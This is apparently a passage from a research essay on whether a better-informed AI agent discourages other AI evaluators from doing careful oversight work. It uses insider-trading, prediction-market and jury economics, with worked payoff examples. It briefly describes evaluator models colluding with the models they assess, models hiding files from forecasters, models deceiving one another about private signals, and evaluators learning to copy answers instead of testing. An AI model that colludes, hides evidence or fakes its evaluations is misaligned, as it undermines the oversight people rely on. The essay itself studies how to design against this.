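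Gómez-Cram and his colleagues searched for insiders separately. In the April version of the study, they flagged 1,950 accounts that had opened within a week before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000, and never traded again. The direction of their bets predicted both prices and outcomes, but their trading volume did not significantly reduce the error in the price. The June version used different criteria and found 967 likely insiders, according to Macey and Enriques. They traded in 6 per cent of markets and accounted for 0.2 per cent of the trading volume and 1.3 per cent of the profits.

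So most of the accuracy came from skilled outsiders, who were active in 78 markets on average and worked largely from public information. These traders resemble the honest evaluators who, according to the first position, could be crowded out. The study gives good reason to pay people who know more than the crowd, but it does little to show that a market needs insiders.

Rare insiders may still be decisive where they appear. Macey and Enriques describe a contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize whose price rose from under 2 per cent to well above 70 per cent in the hours before the announcement. In the market on Nicolás Maduro's removal, by contrast, insiders bet $38,533 at an average price of 7.4 cents and made about $485,000, apparently without moving the price much. An insider in an ordinary market earns more by trading without revealing what it knows, so a large profit can mean the public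 learned very little. A market scoring rule reduces this conflict between profit and disclosure because it pays a trader only for moving the forecast.

### Giving every evaluator the same access

A developer or regulator could also bring inside information into a forecast without favouring a single agent. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build several forecasting models and give each read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI laboratory. The models would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratories carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed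 period.

Each forecast would need terms as exact as a betting contract's. In Abaluck's example, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced safeguards before June 2028. Such events are too rare to test forecasters on, so the agency would first test the models on more frequent ones, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased systems. It would compare their forecasts with those of prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Abaluck judged in June 2026 that the best models were about as good as the median public forecaster and still behind the superforecasters.

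Because every evaluator reads the same files, none has an information advantage over the others, so adverse selection does not arise among them. The arrangement also fits Fishman and Hagerty's finding that prices are most informative when traders are equally well informed. Evaluators might still collude with the models they assess, so Abaluck would use evaluator models from different developers and hide their identities from the laboratories. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, except to the regulator, who would also receive explanations. Laboratories or their models might also hide files, and Abaluck concedes that nobody could entirely prevent models from doing so.

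Crowding out could still occur among forecasters outside the arrangement. Abaluck wants the evaluators to use public prediction market prices, with superforecasters supplementing them until the models are as good. If the agency publishes the insider forecasts, people without access have less reason to do their own research, and the public prices may come to reflect the forecasts they were supposed to inform.

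### Whether the evaluators are still there for the next question

The main objection to this position is that an insider can make today's price more accurate but drive away participants whose trades would inform later prices. According to *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, informed trading is less profitable without noise traders and wide participation, so traders stop collecting information. Leland warned that his model may overstate the benefits of insider trading, partly because it covers only one round of trading. An insider causes uncertainty to be resolved earlier, he noted, and that one-time gain may matter less over many periods.

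Macey and Enriques accept that insiders raise trading costs and may drive others away, but consider this a small loss. They argue that a recreational bettor who leaves loses some entertainment, and that platforms depend on fees and so have their own reasons to keep customers. This argument works only if the people who leave contribute nothing to the price. By their own account, the crowd supplies about 70 per cent of Polymarket's volume and almost no information, but its losses pay for the skilled minority's research. Skilled traders would lose that income if the crowd left.

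How much lost accuracy a developer could accept depends on how often the privileged agent knows the answer. Suppose it knows the answers to some questions and nothing about the rest, and the evaluators cannot tell which. On the questions it can answer, it raises accuracy from the 90 per cent that nine evaluators achieve to 100 per cent. If four evaluators leave, accuracy on the other questions falls to 84 per cent, and the agent is worth having only if it can answer at least 39 per cent of all questions. If the four stay but vote at random, it has to answer 59 per cent. If it could answer only 6 per cent, the share of Polymarket's markets in which likely insiders appeared, a drop of about 0.6 percentage points on the remaining questions would cancel the gain.

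Defenders of the privileged agent therefore have to show that skilled evaluators can still profit from the questions the agent cannot answer. That requires someone else to cover the agent's winnings, as biased bettors do on Kalshi. Bartlett and O'Hara found that informed trades moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in broad ones. Yet trading costs in the narrower markets were only slightly higher, and market makers earned twice as much per contract. Bettors in these markets bought too many "yes" contracts on events that mostly did not happen, and their losses covered the insiders' gains. A market of competent AI models would have no such bettors, so the developer would have to supply the money.

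Skilled traders on Polymarket kept trading profitably from 2023 to 2025 despite the presence of some insiders, but this is only weak reassurance because the likely insiders accounted for just 0.2 per cent of the volume. Whelan's bookmaker does better to close once insiders hold 2.5 per cent of the money bet on a contest between evenly matched teams. In the code review, the privileged agent is one of ten participants and may bet more than any of the others.

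## The case that AI evaluators cannot be driven out as traders are

If the developer supplies the money, honest evaluators no longer need biased bettors or noise traders to cover the privileged agent's winnings. The developer also chooses which models take part, pays for their computing and sets the rules for rewarding them. Unlike a securities analyst who keeps losing to insiders, a model assigned to a code review cannot leave for other work. According to the third position, crowding out is therefore a design fault that a developer can avoid.

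Fishman and Hagerty's model partly supports this position, because the insider made the price more precise when all ten professionals stayed in the market. But those professionals also kept paying for research. A developer can make an AI evaluator take part, but it is harder to make it investigate.

### A market that pays for information

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes an automated market maker that could pay the evaluators. In the code review, it would sell the one-dollar contract on a flaw and a second contract that pays a dollar if the code is clean. If traders have bought *x* of the first and *y* of the second, the total they have paid is measured by a cost function:

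*C* = *b* ln(e^(*x*/*b*) + e^(*y*/*b*))

Each trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises *C*. The current price of a flaw contract is the cost per contract of a very small purchase:

price = e^(*x*/*b*) / (e^(*x*/*b*) + e^(*y*/*b*))

The developer chooses *b*, and traders must buy more contracts to move the price when *b* is larger. Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50 cents. An evaluator must buy 84.7 contracts for 51.1 dollars to raise the price to 70 cents. If the code has a flaw, the evaluator gains 33.6 dollars, and if the code is clean, it loses the 51.1 dollars it paid.

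The same payments follow from a simpler rule. A trader that changes the probability of the true outcome from *p* to *r* receives *b* ln(*r*/*p*), which is negative if the change was in the wrong direction. When the developer adds up these payments, all prices except the first and last cancel. Since the last price cannot exceed 1, the developer can lose at most *b* ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5. With *b* at 100, that is 69.3 dollars, however many models trade. Hanson points out that rational participants should expect a profit in such a market, which is not true of ordinary betting.

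Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) proved in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that a trader that sincerely reports its belief expects a profit of *b* times the information its signal adds to the reports already made. They measure information as a fall in entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of a yes, entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). It is 0.693 when the chance of a flaw is 50 per cent, 0.611 at 70 per cent, and zero when the answer is certain.

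An evaluator whose tests are right 70 per cent of the time therefore removes 0.082 of uncertainty if it reports first, and expects to earn 8.2 dollars. A fully informed agent that reports next removes the other 0.611 and expects to earn 61.1 dollars. If the agent reports first, it earns all 69.3 dollars and the evaluator expects to earn nothing. The table extends the example to nine evaluators whose errors are independent.

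| Order of reports | Each evaluator expects, on average | The privileged agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, then the agent | 8.2 | 61.1 |
| The agent, then one evaluator | 0 | 69.3 |
| Nine evaluators, then the agent | 4.9 | 24.8 |
| Nine evaluators and the agent, in random order | 2.9 | 43.2 |

### When research stops paying

An evaluator that arrives after the agent can leave the price unchanged and lose nothing. The subsidy removes the losses that drove evaluators out of Glosten and Milgrom's market, but it does not restore the reward the agent has taken. If testing costs anything, an evaluator that expects to report after a fully informed agent does better by skipping the tests. The developer could pay for the computing, but then the evaluator would earn the same whether it ran the tests or repeated the price.

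Even the protection against losses depends on how well evaluators infer information from prices. If the agent has moved the price almost to the truth, and an evaluator ignores that move and resets the price to its own estimate of 70 or 30 per cent, the evaluator's expected loss is 61.1 dollars, which goes to the next trader who corrects the price. Such losses are plausible because, in the harder designs, the models in Galanis's markets often failed to infer what others knew from price movements. Galanis also cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real prediction markets that used Hanson's rule. Informed traders were a small minority in those markets, and only they earned the profits expected of informed traders.

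How far effort falls depends on how often the agent knows the answer and on when evaluators must pay for tests. Suppose the agent knows the answer to half of the questions and always reports first. Tests cost 4 dollars, and evaluators must pay before they see the price. Without the agent, all nine evaluators would run the tests, because each would expect to receive 4.9 dollars. With the agent, that expectation halves, and evaluators stop testing until only one still does. On the questions the agent cannot answer, accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 70 per cent, although no evaluator has left or lost money to the agent. If the agent and the nine evaluators report in random order instead, eight evaluators still find testing worthwhile.

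The developer can fix the problem in this example in two ways. It can raise *b* to 162, which brings all nine evaluators back but increases its maximum loss from 69 to 112 dollars. Or it can let evaluators see the price before they pay for a test. They would then skip the questions the agent has settled and work on the ones it has left open, stopping when another test was no longer worth 4 dollars. Accuracy on the open questions would be about 89 per cent, almost as high as if all nine had run their tests.

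The second repair works only if the agent reports promptly. Kong and Schoenebeck show that prompt reporting is an equilibrium when the participants' signals are substitutes, meaning that their errors are independent given the true answer. A substitute signal is worth less once the price reflects another. In the example, the first of two evaluators expects 8.2 dollars and the second 6.9, so each would rather report early. An agent that has read the logs likewise expects to earn more by reporting first.

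### Evidence that the agent does not have

Evaluators can still earn money after the agent reports if they know something it does not. If the logs pointed to the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, the agent would move the price to 90 or 10 cents, and an evaluator with independent tests would then expect to earn 3.0 dollars. That is less than the tests cost in the example, so no evaluator would run them. Yet combining all nine sets of tests with the logs would raise accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, halving the number of wrong verdicts. Once the price reaches 99 cents, a set of tests is worth only 34 cents to an evaluator.

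*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) studies this problem in a market where traders can buy a signal before each report. A trader who buys nothing and repeats the last price is certain to break even. However little a signal costs, it costs more than a trader could gain from it once the price is close enough to certainty. If everyone else is repeating the last price, each trader does best to repeat it too, even when the traders' combined private information would reveal the true value.

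They found that if a contract pays a different amount in every possible state of the world, sufficiently cheap signals lead the market to the truth, whoever is trading and whatever they know at the start. If the contract is yes-or-no, and several states count as "yes" and several as "no", the market can fail to reach the truth for some distributions of knowledge among the traders, however cheap signals become, as long as they are not free. The contract on the code is of this second type if there are several possible flaws and several ways for the code to be safe. A contract whose payment depended on which flaw was present would reduce this risk.

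The agent and the evaluators may also hold evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose the logs show which of two settings the system will use, and tests show which setting makes the code fail. Neither fact alone changes the 50 per cent chance of failure, but together they show whether the code will fail. The first to report therefore earns nothing and leaves the full 69.3 dollars available to the second. Kong and Schoenebeck call such signals complements, and show that waiting as long as possible is then an equilibrium. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that in every equilibrium each trader reports truthfully at its last opportunity, so the order of the final turns determines who earns the reward.

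A participant can also profit from research that someone else paid for. In an example by Galanis and Mikhalishchev, a contract is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, and two traders with different partial knowledge both estimate 1.5. The first buys a noisy signal and lowers the price to 1.2. The second already knew that the value was either 0 or 3, and the price change reveals that it is 0. If the market scores reports by squared error, the second trader earns 1.44, while the first earns 0.81 before paying for the signal. A privileged agent with incomplete information could use the evaluators' tests in the same way.

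### Jurors who leave the decision to others

Jurors do not trade with one another, so a privileged agent cannot win money from them. But they may still have reason to leave the decision to someone better informed. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why some voters abstain even when voting is free. In its example, all the voters want a reform adopted only if its cost is low, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do.

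If the uninformed voters all opposed the reform, as seems natural, one of their votes could change the result only when informed voters had supported it, which they do only when its cost is low. Each uninformed voter would therefore want to support it instead. But if they all supported it, each would want to switch back. Abstaining avoids this problem because it lets the informed voters decide.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also considered partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. In a large election, uninformed voters support the side with fewer partisans. Only as many of them vote as are needed to cancel the other side's lead, and the rest abstain. If there are too few to cancel it, they all vote. Large elections almost always produce the result that fully informed voters would have chosen, so abstention helps. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to voters with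 evidence of their own, many of whom ignore it and abstain. These voters are closer than uninformed voters to evaluators whose tests are right 70 per cent of the time.

Whether abstention would help a jury depends on how often the privileged agent knows the answer. Suppose the nine evaluators and the agent decide by majority, with a coin toss if they tie. When the agent knows the answer, the verdict is right 94 per cent of the time if everyone votes and always right if the nine abstain. When the agent knows nothing and abstains, the verdict is right 90 per cent of the time if the nine vote and 50 per cent of the time if they abstain too. If the nine cannot tell these cases apart, abstaining together improves accuracy only when the agent knows the answer to at least 87 per cent of the questions.

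The developer can require every juror to vote, but a juror with no reason to do research can comply by guessing. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models a committee of identical members who vote after gathering information, which takes effort. Each member does all the work of its own research but shares the benefit of a better decision with the others, so members do less research than would be best for the group. Persico found that a rule requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be the best choice only if each member's information is accurate enough. The model has no privileged member, but the same reasoning suggests that adding one would weaken the others' incentive to do research.

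On a jury of nine, one evaluator's vote decides the verdict 13.6 per cent of the time, so running its tests instead of guessing makes a correct verdict only 2.7 percentage points more likely. If a fully informed agent joins the jury, that gain falls to 1.8 points. An evaluator that cares only about the verdict therefore has a third less reason to run its tests, even though the agent has just one vote. In a variant of the model in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, only one member goes to the trouble of becoming informed, and the others rely on that member. The uninformed members are still useful because they make the committee more expensive to bribe.

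### Groups that follow an expert too closely

*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2015) reports a laboratory test of whether people give an expert the right amount of weight. Groups of 7 or 15 decided which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65 per cent of the time, and in some groups everyone also saw an expert's hint that was right 70 per cent of the time. In each of 60 rounds, the members voted at the same time, without discussion.

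In theory, a group of 15 whose members ignore the expert and follow their private hints is right 88.7 per cent of the time. The group does best, at 89.2 per cent, if one member votes with the expert and the other 14 follow their own hints. But there is also an equilibrium in which nearly everyone follows the expert. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently, and the group is right only as often as the expert is.

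The participants behaved much as they would in that equilibrium. When the two hints disagreed, members followed their own only about a third of the time. The groups of 15 sided with the expert in every round and were right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 per cent for groups without an expert. Groups of 7 did about equally well with and without an expert, partly because members of groups without one often voted against their own hints. Neither size of group moved towards the better strategy over sixty rounds of feedback.

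Following the expert would have been the best strategy if the expert had been right more than 92 per cent of the time in groups of 7, or 99 per cent in groups of 15. By the same formula, nine evaluators who are each right 70 per cent of the time should let an expert decide only if it is right at least 98.6 per cent of the time. An agent meets that standard if it has read a decisive log entry, but not if it has only a useful, uncertain clue. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest giving the expert's opinion to only a few members, so that it cannot sway a majority.

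### Paying each evaluator for its own report

Evaluators have little reason to work in a jury, because each has little effect on the verdict, or in Hanson's market once the agent has reported. The developer could avoid both problems by paying each evaluator for its own accuracy. Suppose it keeps all reports secret until the end and uses Hanson's formula to score each one against the starting probability of 50 per cent. Each evaluator then expects to earn 8.2 dollars whether or not the agent knows the answer, so a test that costs 4 dollars is always worth running.

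Paying for each report separately costs more than a shared market, because the developer pays several times for overlapping information. With nine evaluators and a fully informed agent, its expected bill is about 143 dollars, compared with 69 in the shared market. The developer also has to combine the reports itself, and it cannot pay anyone until it learns the right answer. If evaluators could see the agent's report first, they could earn as much as the agent by copying it.

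Other work on committees also finds that payments have to encourage research as well as honest reporting. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) examines the potential and limits of paying committee members to become informed, and concludes that a committee should never have only one member. *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004) finds that the best design may use members' information less efficiently than a statistician would, because this gives them more reason to gather it. A developer might therefore do better to give the privileged agent's report less weight than its accuracy justifies, if that keeps the other evaluators working.

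### Training as a substitute for exit

A model that cannot leave may still learn to stop evaluating carefully. This is a conjecture, but it follows from how reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned an above-average reward. Suppose a developer rewards an evaluator only for beating an opponent that has read the logs, and the opponent always wins. Careful testing and careless guessing then earn the same reward, so training does not favour testing. If the developer also penalises computing time, guessing earns more. If the evaluator can see the opponent's answer and gets credit for matching it, training favours copying.

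This could do more lasting damage than exit. A trader who leaves because of insiders can return once they are gone, but a model that has learned not to run tests may also skip them on questions where no privileged agent is present. Professionals in Fishman and Hagerty's model also stop leaving once those who remain can cover their costs. But if the nine evaluators are copies of one model, each training update changes all of them, and they could all stop testing together.

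Losing to an agent does not necessarily drive an evaluator out. If the agent wins because it reads code more skilfully, the evaluator can learn to do the same, though practice will not reveal the contents of a hidden log. The evaluator might also learn to recognise the questions on which the agent has an advantage and save its effort for the rest. This is more likely if training includes many questions the agent cannot answer and rewards the evaluator for its own accuracy.

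The nearest evidence comes from Galanis, who gave models a summary of what had worked in 1,772 earlier markets and then ran another 1,728. The models did not get better at combining their information, and they deceived one another more often about their private signals. But Galanis put the summary in the models' instructions rather than retraining them, and no trader held the whole answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would change if it were trained on thousands of losses to a better-informed opponent.

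## Whether skilled participants leave real markets when insiders trade

Economists can study this question by comparing markets before and after governments changed the rules on insiders. Between 1990 and the end of 1998, 29 countries prosecuted an insider trader for the first time. If insiders had been keeping skilled outsiders away, more of those outsiders should have participated after these prosecutions.

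Insider trading affects two groups of skilled outsiders differently, so one group could leave the market while the other stays. Analysts, and the investors who use their research, supply information. An analyst loses the profit from a discovery if an insider has already traded on it. Market makers supply liquidity by posting prices at which other people can trade, and they do not need to know much about the company. They lose money on each trade with an insider but may be able to recover it from other customers.

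### Analysts after the first prosecution

In *Insider Trading Restrictions and Analysts' Incentives to Follow Firms* (2005), Bushman, Piotroski and Smith studied how insider trading laws and their enforcement affect analyst coverage. An early version, described in Chicago Booth's *Buy, Sell, or Hold*, covered 100 countries from 1987 to 1998 and measured the average number of analysts following a company and the share of listed companies with any analyst. Both figures rose after a country's first prosecution. Passing a law had no clear effect, which Piotroski attributed to analysts' doubts that governments would enforce it. Those doubts were reasonable, since *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had such laws but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone.

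The number of analysts was growing worldwide in those years, so Bushman and his colleagues controlled for the calendar year, the date when a country opened its stock market to foreign capital, and foreign investment. Enforcement was still linked to an increase in analysts. But the increase was much larger in emerging markets than in developed ones, and Smith pointed out that a first prosecution is a powerful signal in a country without much prior rule of law. Analysts may have come because the government had started to protect investors in general, and the data cannot show whether they came for that reason or because insiders had left.

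Bhattacharya and Daouk found the same pattern in the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a country's shares. It did not change when a country passed a law against insider trading, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. In some countries that passed a law but did not enforce it, the cost of equity rose (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009, *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*). These results concern everyone, skilled or not, who might lose money to an insider. They suggest that outsiders want compensation for that risk, as adverse selection predicts, but they don't show that anyone stopped doing research.

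Analysts can also affect how much insiders trade. *Analyst talent, information, and insider trading*, which uses data from 1984 to 2018, found that insiders traded less in a company's shares after an analyst began to cover it and more after one stopped. Talented analysts accounted for most of the change. Analysts who can see insiders' trades have less to fear from them, and some do better when insiders are active. Li, Mukherjee and Sen (2017), in *Inside Brokers*, identified the broker each corporate insider used and found that analysts at that broker forecast the company's earnings 10 to 20 per cent more accurately than other analysts did.

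### Whether prices became more accurate

Having more analysts does not guarantee better prices. Fernandes and Ferreira (2009), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, studied share prices in 24 developed and 24 emerging markets from 1980 to 2003. They measured how much of the variation in each share's monthly returns followed the local and US stock markets, and treated the rest as specific to the company. The company-specific part tends to be larger when investors research companies one by one, because news then reaches each share separately and the shares are less likely to rise and fall together. It averaged 81 per cent of the variation in the United States and 27 per cent in Sri Lanka.

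Fernandes and Ferreira compared the three years before a country's first prosecution with the three years after it. In developed markets, the company-specific share rose from 59.2 to 64.7 per cent on average, and it rose in 14 of the 15 countries. The exception was Japan, where the first prosecution came in the same year as a stock market crash. In emerging markets, the average fell from 51.6 to 41.3 per cent, and the share rose in only three of ten countries.

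They also analysed yearly data for as many countries as they could, allowing for differences such as the number of listed companies and the volatility of economic growth. They estimated that enforcement raises the figure in a typical developed market from 58 per cent to about 64, but makes no significant difference in an emerging one. When they analysed developed markets alone with the same controls, the gain fell to about four percentage points and was of borderline statistical significance.

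The measure is open to dispute because a share price can also move independently of the market for no good reason. Fernandes and Ferreira therefore checked how well share prices predicted companies' later earnings. After enforcement, prices predicted earnings better in developed markets but not in emerging ones, which supports their reading. The measure's sharp fall in emerging markets deserves more suspicion. In seven of those ten countries, the three years after the first prosecution included 1997 or 1998, when financial crises were spreading through emerging economies, and shares fall together in a crisis whatever the law on insider trading.

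Analyst coverage grew most in emerging markets, but prices there became no more accurate. Fishman and Hagerty's model can produce this pattern. When research is expensive, as in the earlier example with two professionals, banning the insider brings both back but makes the price less precise. When research is cheap, as in the example with ten, the ban brings back four professionals and makes the price more precise. Emerging markets would resemble the first case and developed markets the second. Fernandes and Ferreira offer much the same explanation, and add that enforcement improved prices only in countries with good courts, investor protection and financial reporting.

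Alternatively, the number of analysts may be a poor measure of how much anyone knows. Fernandes and Ferreira cite earlier research in which shares followed by more analysts moved more closely with the market. Many analysts seem to pass on news about whole industries, and *Analyst talent, information, and insider trading* found that abler analysts supply more of the news about individual companies. A developer that judged its panel by the number of evaluators who voted would have the same problem.

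There is also evidence for the old worry that enforcement makes prices less informative. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, used records of 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and two changes in the penalties insiders could expect. When the legal risk was higher, insiders traded earlier and less aggressively, and kept to their more valuable tips. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta concluded that these results support the worry. Their study measured the information insiders withhold, while the cross-country studies measure the net effect of that loss and whatever information outsiders add. In developed markets, outsiders seem to add modestly more than insiders withhold.

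### Insiders who choose their moment

Market makers can protect themselves only from informed traders they can detect. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) tested the usual methods of detection on activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company before announcing that they will press for changes, and who know that the announcement will raise the share price. On days when activists bought, the price rose, but the standard measures of adverse selection were lower than usual. The activists had picked days when trading was easy, and they often posted their own offers to buy and waited for sellers instead of accepting the prices on display.

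*Becker Meets Kyle*, an earlier version of Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's study, found that insiders whom US regulators prosecuted for illegal trading had also adjusted the size and timing of their trades to market conditions and to the value of their information.

Low trading costs are therefore weaker evidence that insiders are rare in a market. The timing of insiders' trades also affects who bears the losses. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker knows what share of traders are insiders and charges everyone accordingly, so honest traders can judge the risk from the price. If insiders trade when the price shows no sign of them, honest traders stay and lose money. In AI oversight, a privileged agent could time its bets in the same way if it could choose which questions to bet on and when. Requiring every participant to report on every question at a fixed time would remove most of that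 freedom.

### How market makers fare on Kalshi

Kalshi, a US prediction market, publishes trade records that stock exchanges do not. Each record shows who posted the price (the market maker) and which side the other party (the taker) bought. Every contract pays a dollar or nothing, so anyone can work out what each side won or lost. Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets, from July 2021 to March 2026. In 15,516 of these markets, the outcome depended on one person or company, and a handful of people may have known it in advance. Examples include whether an executive would say a given word on an earnings call or whether a celebrity would attend the Super Bowl. The rest were broad markets on topics such as inflation, stock indices and the price of bitcoin, where nobody is likely to have decisive private knowledge.

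To detect informed trading, Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's history into five-minute intervals and estimated how far net buying moved the odds. Orders should have little lasting effect on the price unless the traders placing them know something. Their estimate implies that when the price was near 50 cents, net buying of 1,000 contracts raised it almost 3 cents more in a market about one person or company than in a broad one. Nearly all of the movement lasted. The measure captures trading based on research as well as secrets, so it shows where informed traders are active but not how many are insiders.

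Market makers don't cover the cost of trading against insiders by charging more for each trade. If a fifth of takers know the outcome and the price is 50 cents, a market maker must charge 10 cents above or below that price to break even. Glosten and Milgrom's model gives the same figure. The average charge on Kalshi was about 3 cents, which is enough to break even only if no more than 6 per cent of takers are informed. Where the data allowed a close comparison, the charge was about a cent higher in markets about one person or company. The standard theory predicts that market makers would abandon these markets, but they earned more in them.

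| | One person or company | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which market makers won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain on a winning contract | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss on a losing contract | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Markets in which they made money overall | 66.5% | 49.4% |

Bartlett and O'Hara split market makers' profit into two parts, one from the size of their gains and losses and one from how often they win. In markets about one person or company, a market maker that won exactly half of its contracts would lose an average of 3.40 cents per contract, because its average loss is larger than its average gain. Winning 63.4 per cent instead of 50 adds 5.31 cents, which leaves a profit of 1.91 cents. In broad markets, a market maker that won half of its contracts would lose 1.19 cents per contract, and its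 actual win rate adds 2.01 cents, which leaves a profit of 0.82 cents.

The market makers' high win rate overstates their advantage. In the markets about one person or company, takers paid an average of 38.9 cents per contract. If that had been a fair price, takers would have won about 39 per cent of the time and market makers about 61 per cent, and the market makers would have made no profit. They profited because takers won about two percentage points less often than the prices they paid implied.

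### The bettors who pay

That difference comes mainly from people who bet that something will happen. In markets about one person or company, takers bought "yes" on 61 per cent of the contracts, but only about a third of the contracts paid out on "yes". The typical "yes" price was 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points in broad markets. Contracts priced in the forties paid out 37 per cent of the time. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether somebody would say a particular word. The average "yes" bettor in those markets lost about 11 per cent of the stake.

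In markets about one person or company, market makers had a thin margin, taking in about $1.23 from mistaken takers for every dollar they paid to correct ones. When these markets ended in "no", market makers gained $18.2 million from takers who had bought "yes" and lost $12.0 million to takers who had bought "no". When the markets ended in "yes", market makers gained $6.7 million from the takers who were wrong and lost $8.3 million to those who were right. Many of the correct takers were merely lucky, so the insiders' share of the winnings is unknown.

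Market makers' profits from uninformed traders do not always cover their losses to better-informed ones. In February 2026, Jeff Bezos's stepson reportedly mentioned the family's Super Bowl plans at a fraternity event, and other members bet that Bezos would not attend. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30. Market makers lost money to the early informed bets but finished $29,274 ahead because other people kept buying "yes" at an average of 19 cents. A month earlier, Kalshi had offered a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. The co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers" and the price of "yes" jumped, but traders who had read the rules realised that only the exact phrase counted. They bought "no" for 40 minutes while the price of "yes" fell from about 90 cents to below 40, and market makers lost $85,407 during the interview. Those traders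 had no inside information, which suggests that careful readers of the rules can cost market makers as much as insiders do.

Traders could remove the bias by selling "yes" everywhere, but they would be selling to insiders as well as optimists, with no good way to hedge. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that a market maker dealing only with "yes" buyers would have earned $9.9 million, compared with $4.6 million from dealing with both sides, but its results would have varied more than three times as much from one market to the next. The worst fifth of its markets all ended in "yes", and in many of them the buyers presumably knew something.

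The bias has grown with the exchange. Monthly trading in markets about one person or company rose from 0.3 million contracts to more than 80 million. Takers' tendency to pick the losing side was negligible until late 2024 and then grew steadily. Market makers' profit stayed between one and three cents per contract throughout. New optimistic traders joined about as fast as better-informed traders' winnings grew.

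### When the orders all run one way

Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether a measure they adapted from stock markets could predict when market makers do badly, which averages don't show. The measure is called VPIN, short for volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. They divided each market's trading into blocks of $500, then took the difference between the money spent on "yes" and on "no" in each block and divided it by the total. A block with $400 on one side and $100 on the other scores 0.6, and a completely one-sided block scores 1. They averaged the score over the previous 20 blocks and looked at what market makers earned on the next one.

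The analysis covers only blocks with prices between 30 and 70 cents, because trading can become one-sided near the end of a market even when no one has private information. By then, everyone buys the side that is obviously going to win.

In markets about one person or company, market makers earned between $36 and $46 per block when the average score was in the lower four fifths of its range. They lost $12 per block in the top fifth, and $68 at scores above 0.94. In broad markets the score did not predict their earnings. The results differ because one-sided trading means different things in the two kinds of market. If people buy "yes" on a bitcoin contract because bitcoin has just risen, the price may fall again before the contract ends. A rush of bets on whether Bezos will attend an event probably comes from people who have heard something, and he is unlikely to change his mind. Markets about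 one person or company ended in "yes" 36 per cent of the time after very one-sided trading towards "yes", compared with 22 per cent after very one-sided trading towards "no".

The evidence for the measure is decent but not overwhelming. It rests on 534 markets, and when Bartlett and O'Hara looked only at prices between 40 and 60 cents, the effect on market makers' dollar profits was no longer statistically significant, though the chance of a loss still rose. A market maker that used the measure could withdraw for an hour and come back. Liquidity might then disappear when informed traders are most active, even in a market where market makers earn good profits on average.

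### Who stayed away and who loses

Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, which are among the largest market makers in shares, stayed out of Kalshi during the study period. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute their absence partly to the lack of any way to hedge a position, so it is not clear evidence that insiders drove skilled participants away. Susquehanna, the most prominent firm to enter, had experience in sports betting. Only about 5 per cent of matched bets involve a big institution, and more than 2,000 smaller market makers handle the rest.

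The study's profit figures also leave out trading fees. Since April 2025, market makers in some Kalshi markets have paid between 0.02 and 0.44 cents per contract. The highest fee would take almost a quarter of the 1.91-cent profit and more than half of the 0.82-cent profit. The calculation assumes that market makers hold their contracts to the end. Bartlett and O'Hara could check this on Polymarket, where market makers held 92 per cent of their positions in single-event markets to the end.

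A more serious gap for the dispute over crowding out is that nobody has counted the people who research the questions being traded. Bartlett and O'Hara show that suppliers of liquidity survive and that informed orders keep arriving, but not how many people would study these questions if no insiders traded. Kalshi's rules have long banned trading on inside knowledge, but it set up a system of surveillance and enforcement only in February 2026, a month before the data end. Counting consistently skilled traders before and after that date would help fill the gap, and would be the nearest equivalent to the work of Bushman and his colleagues.

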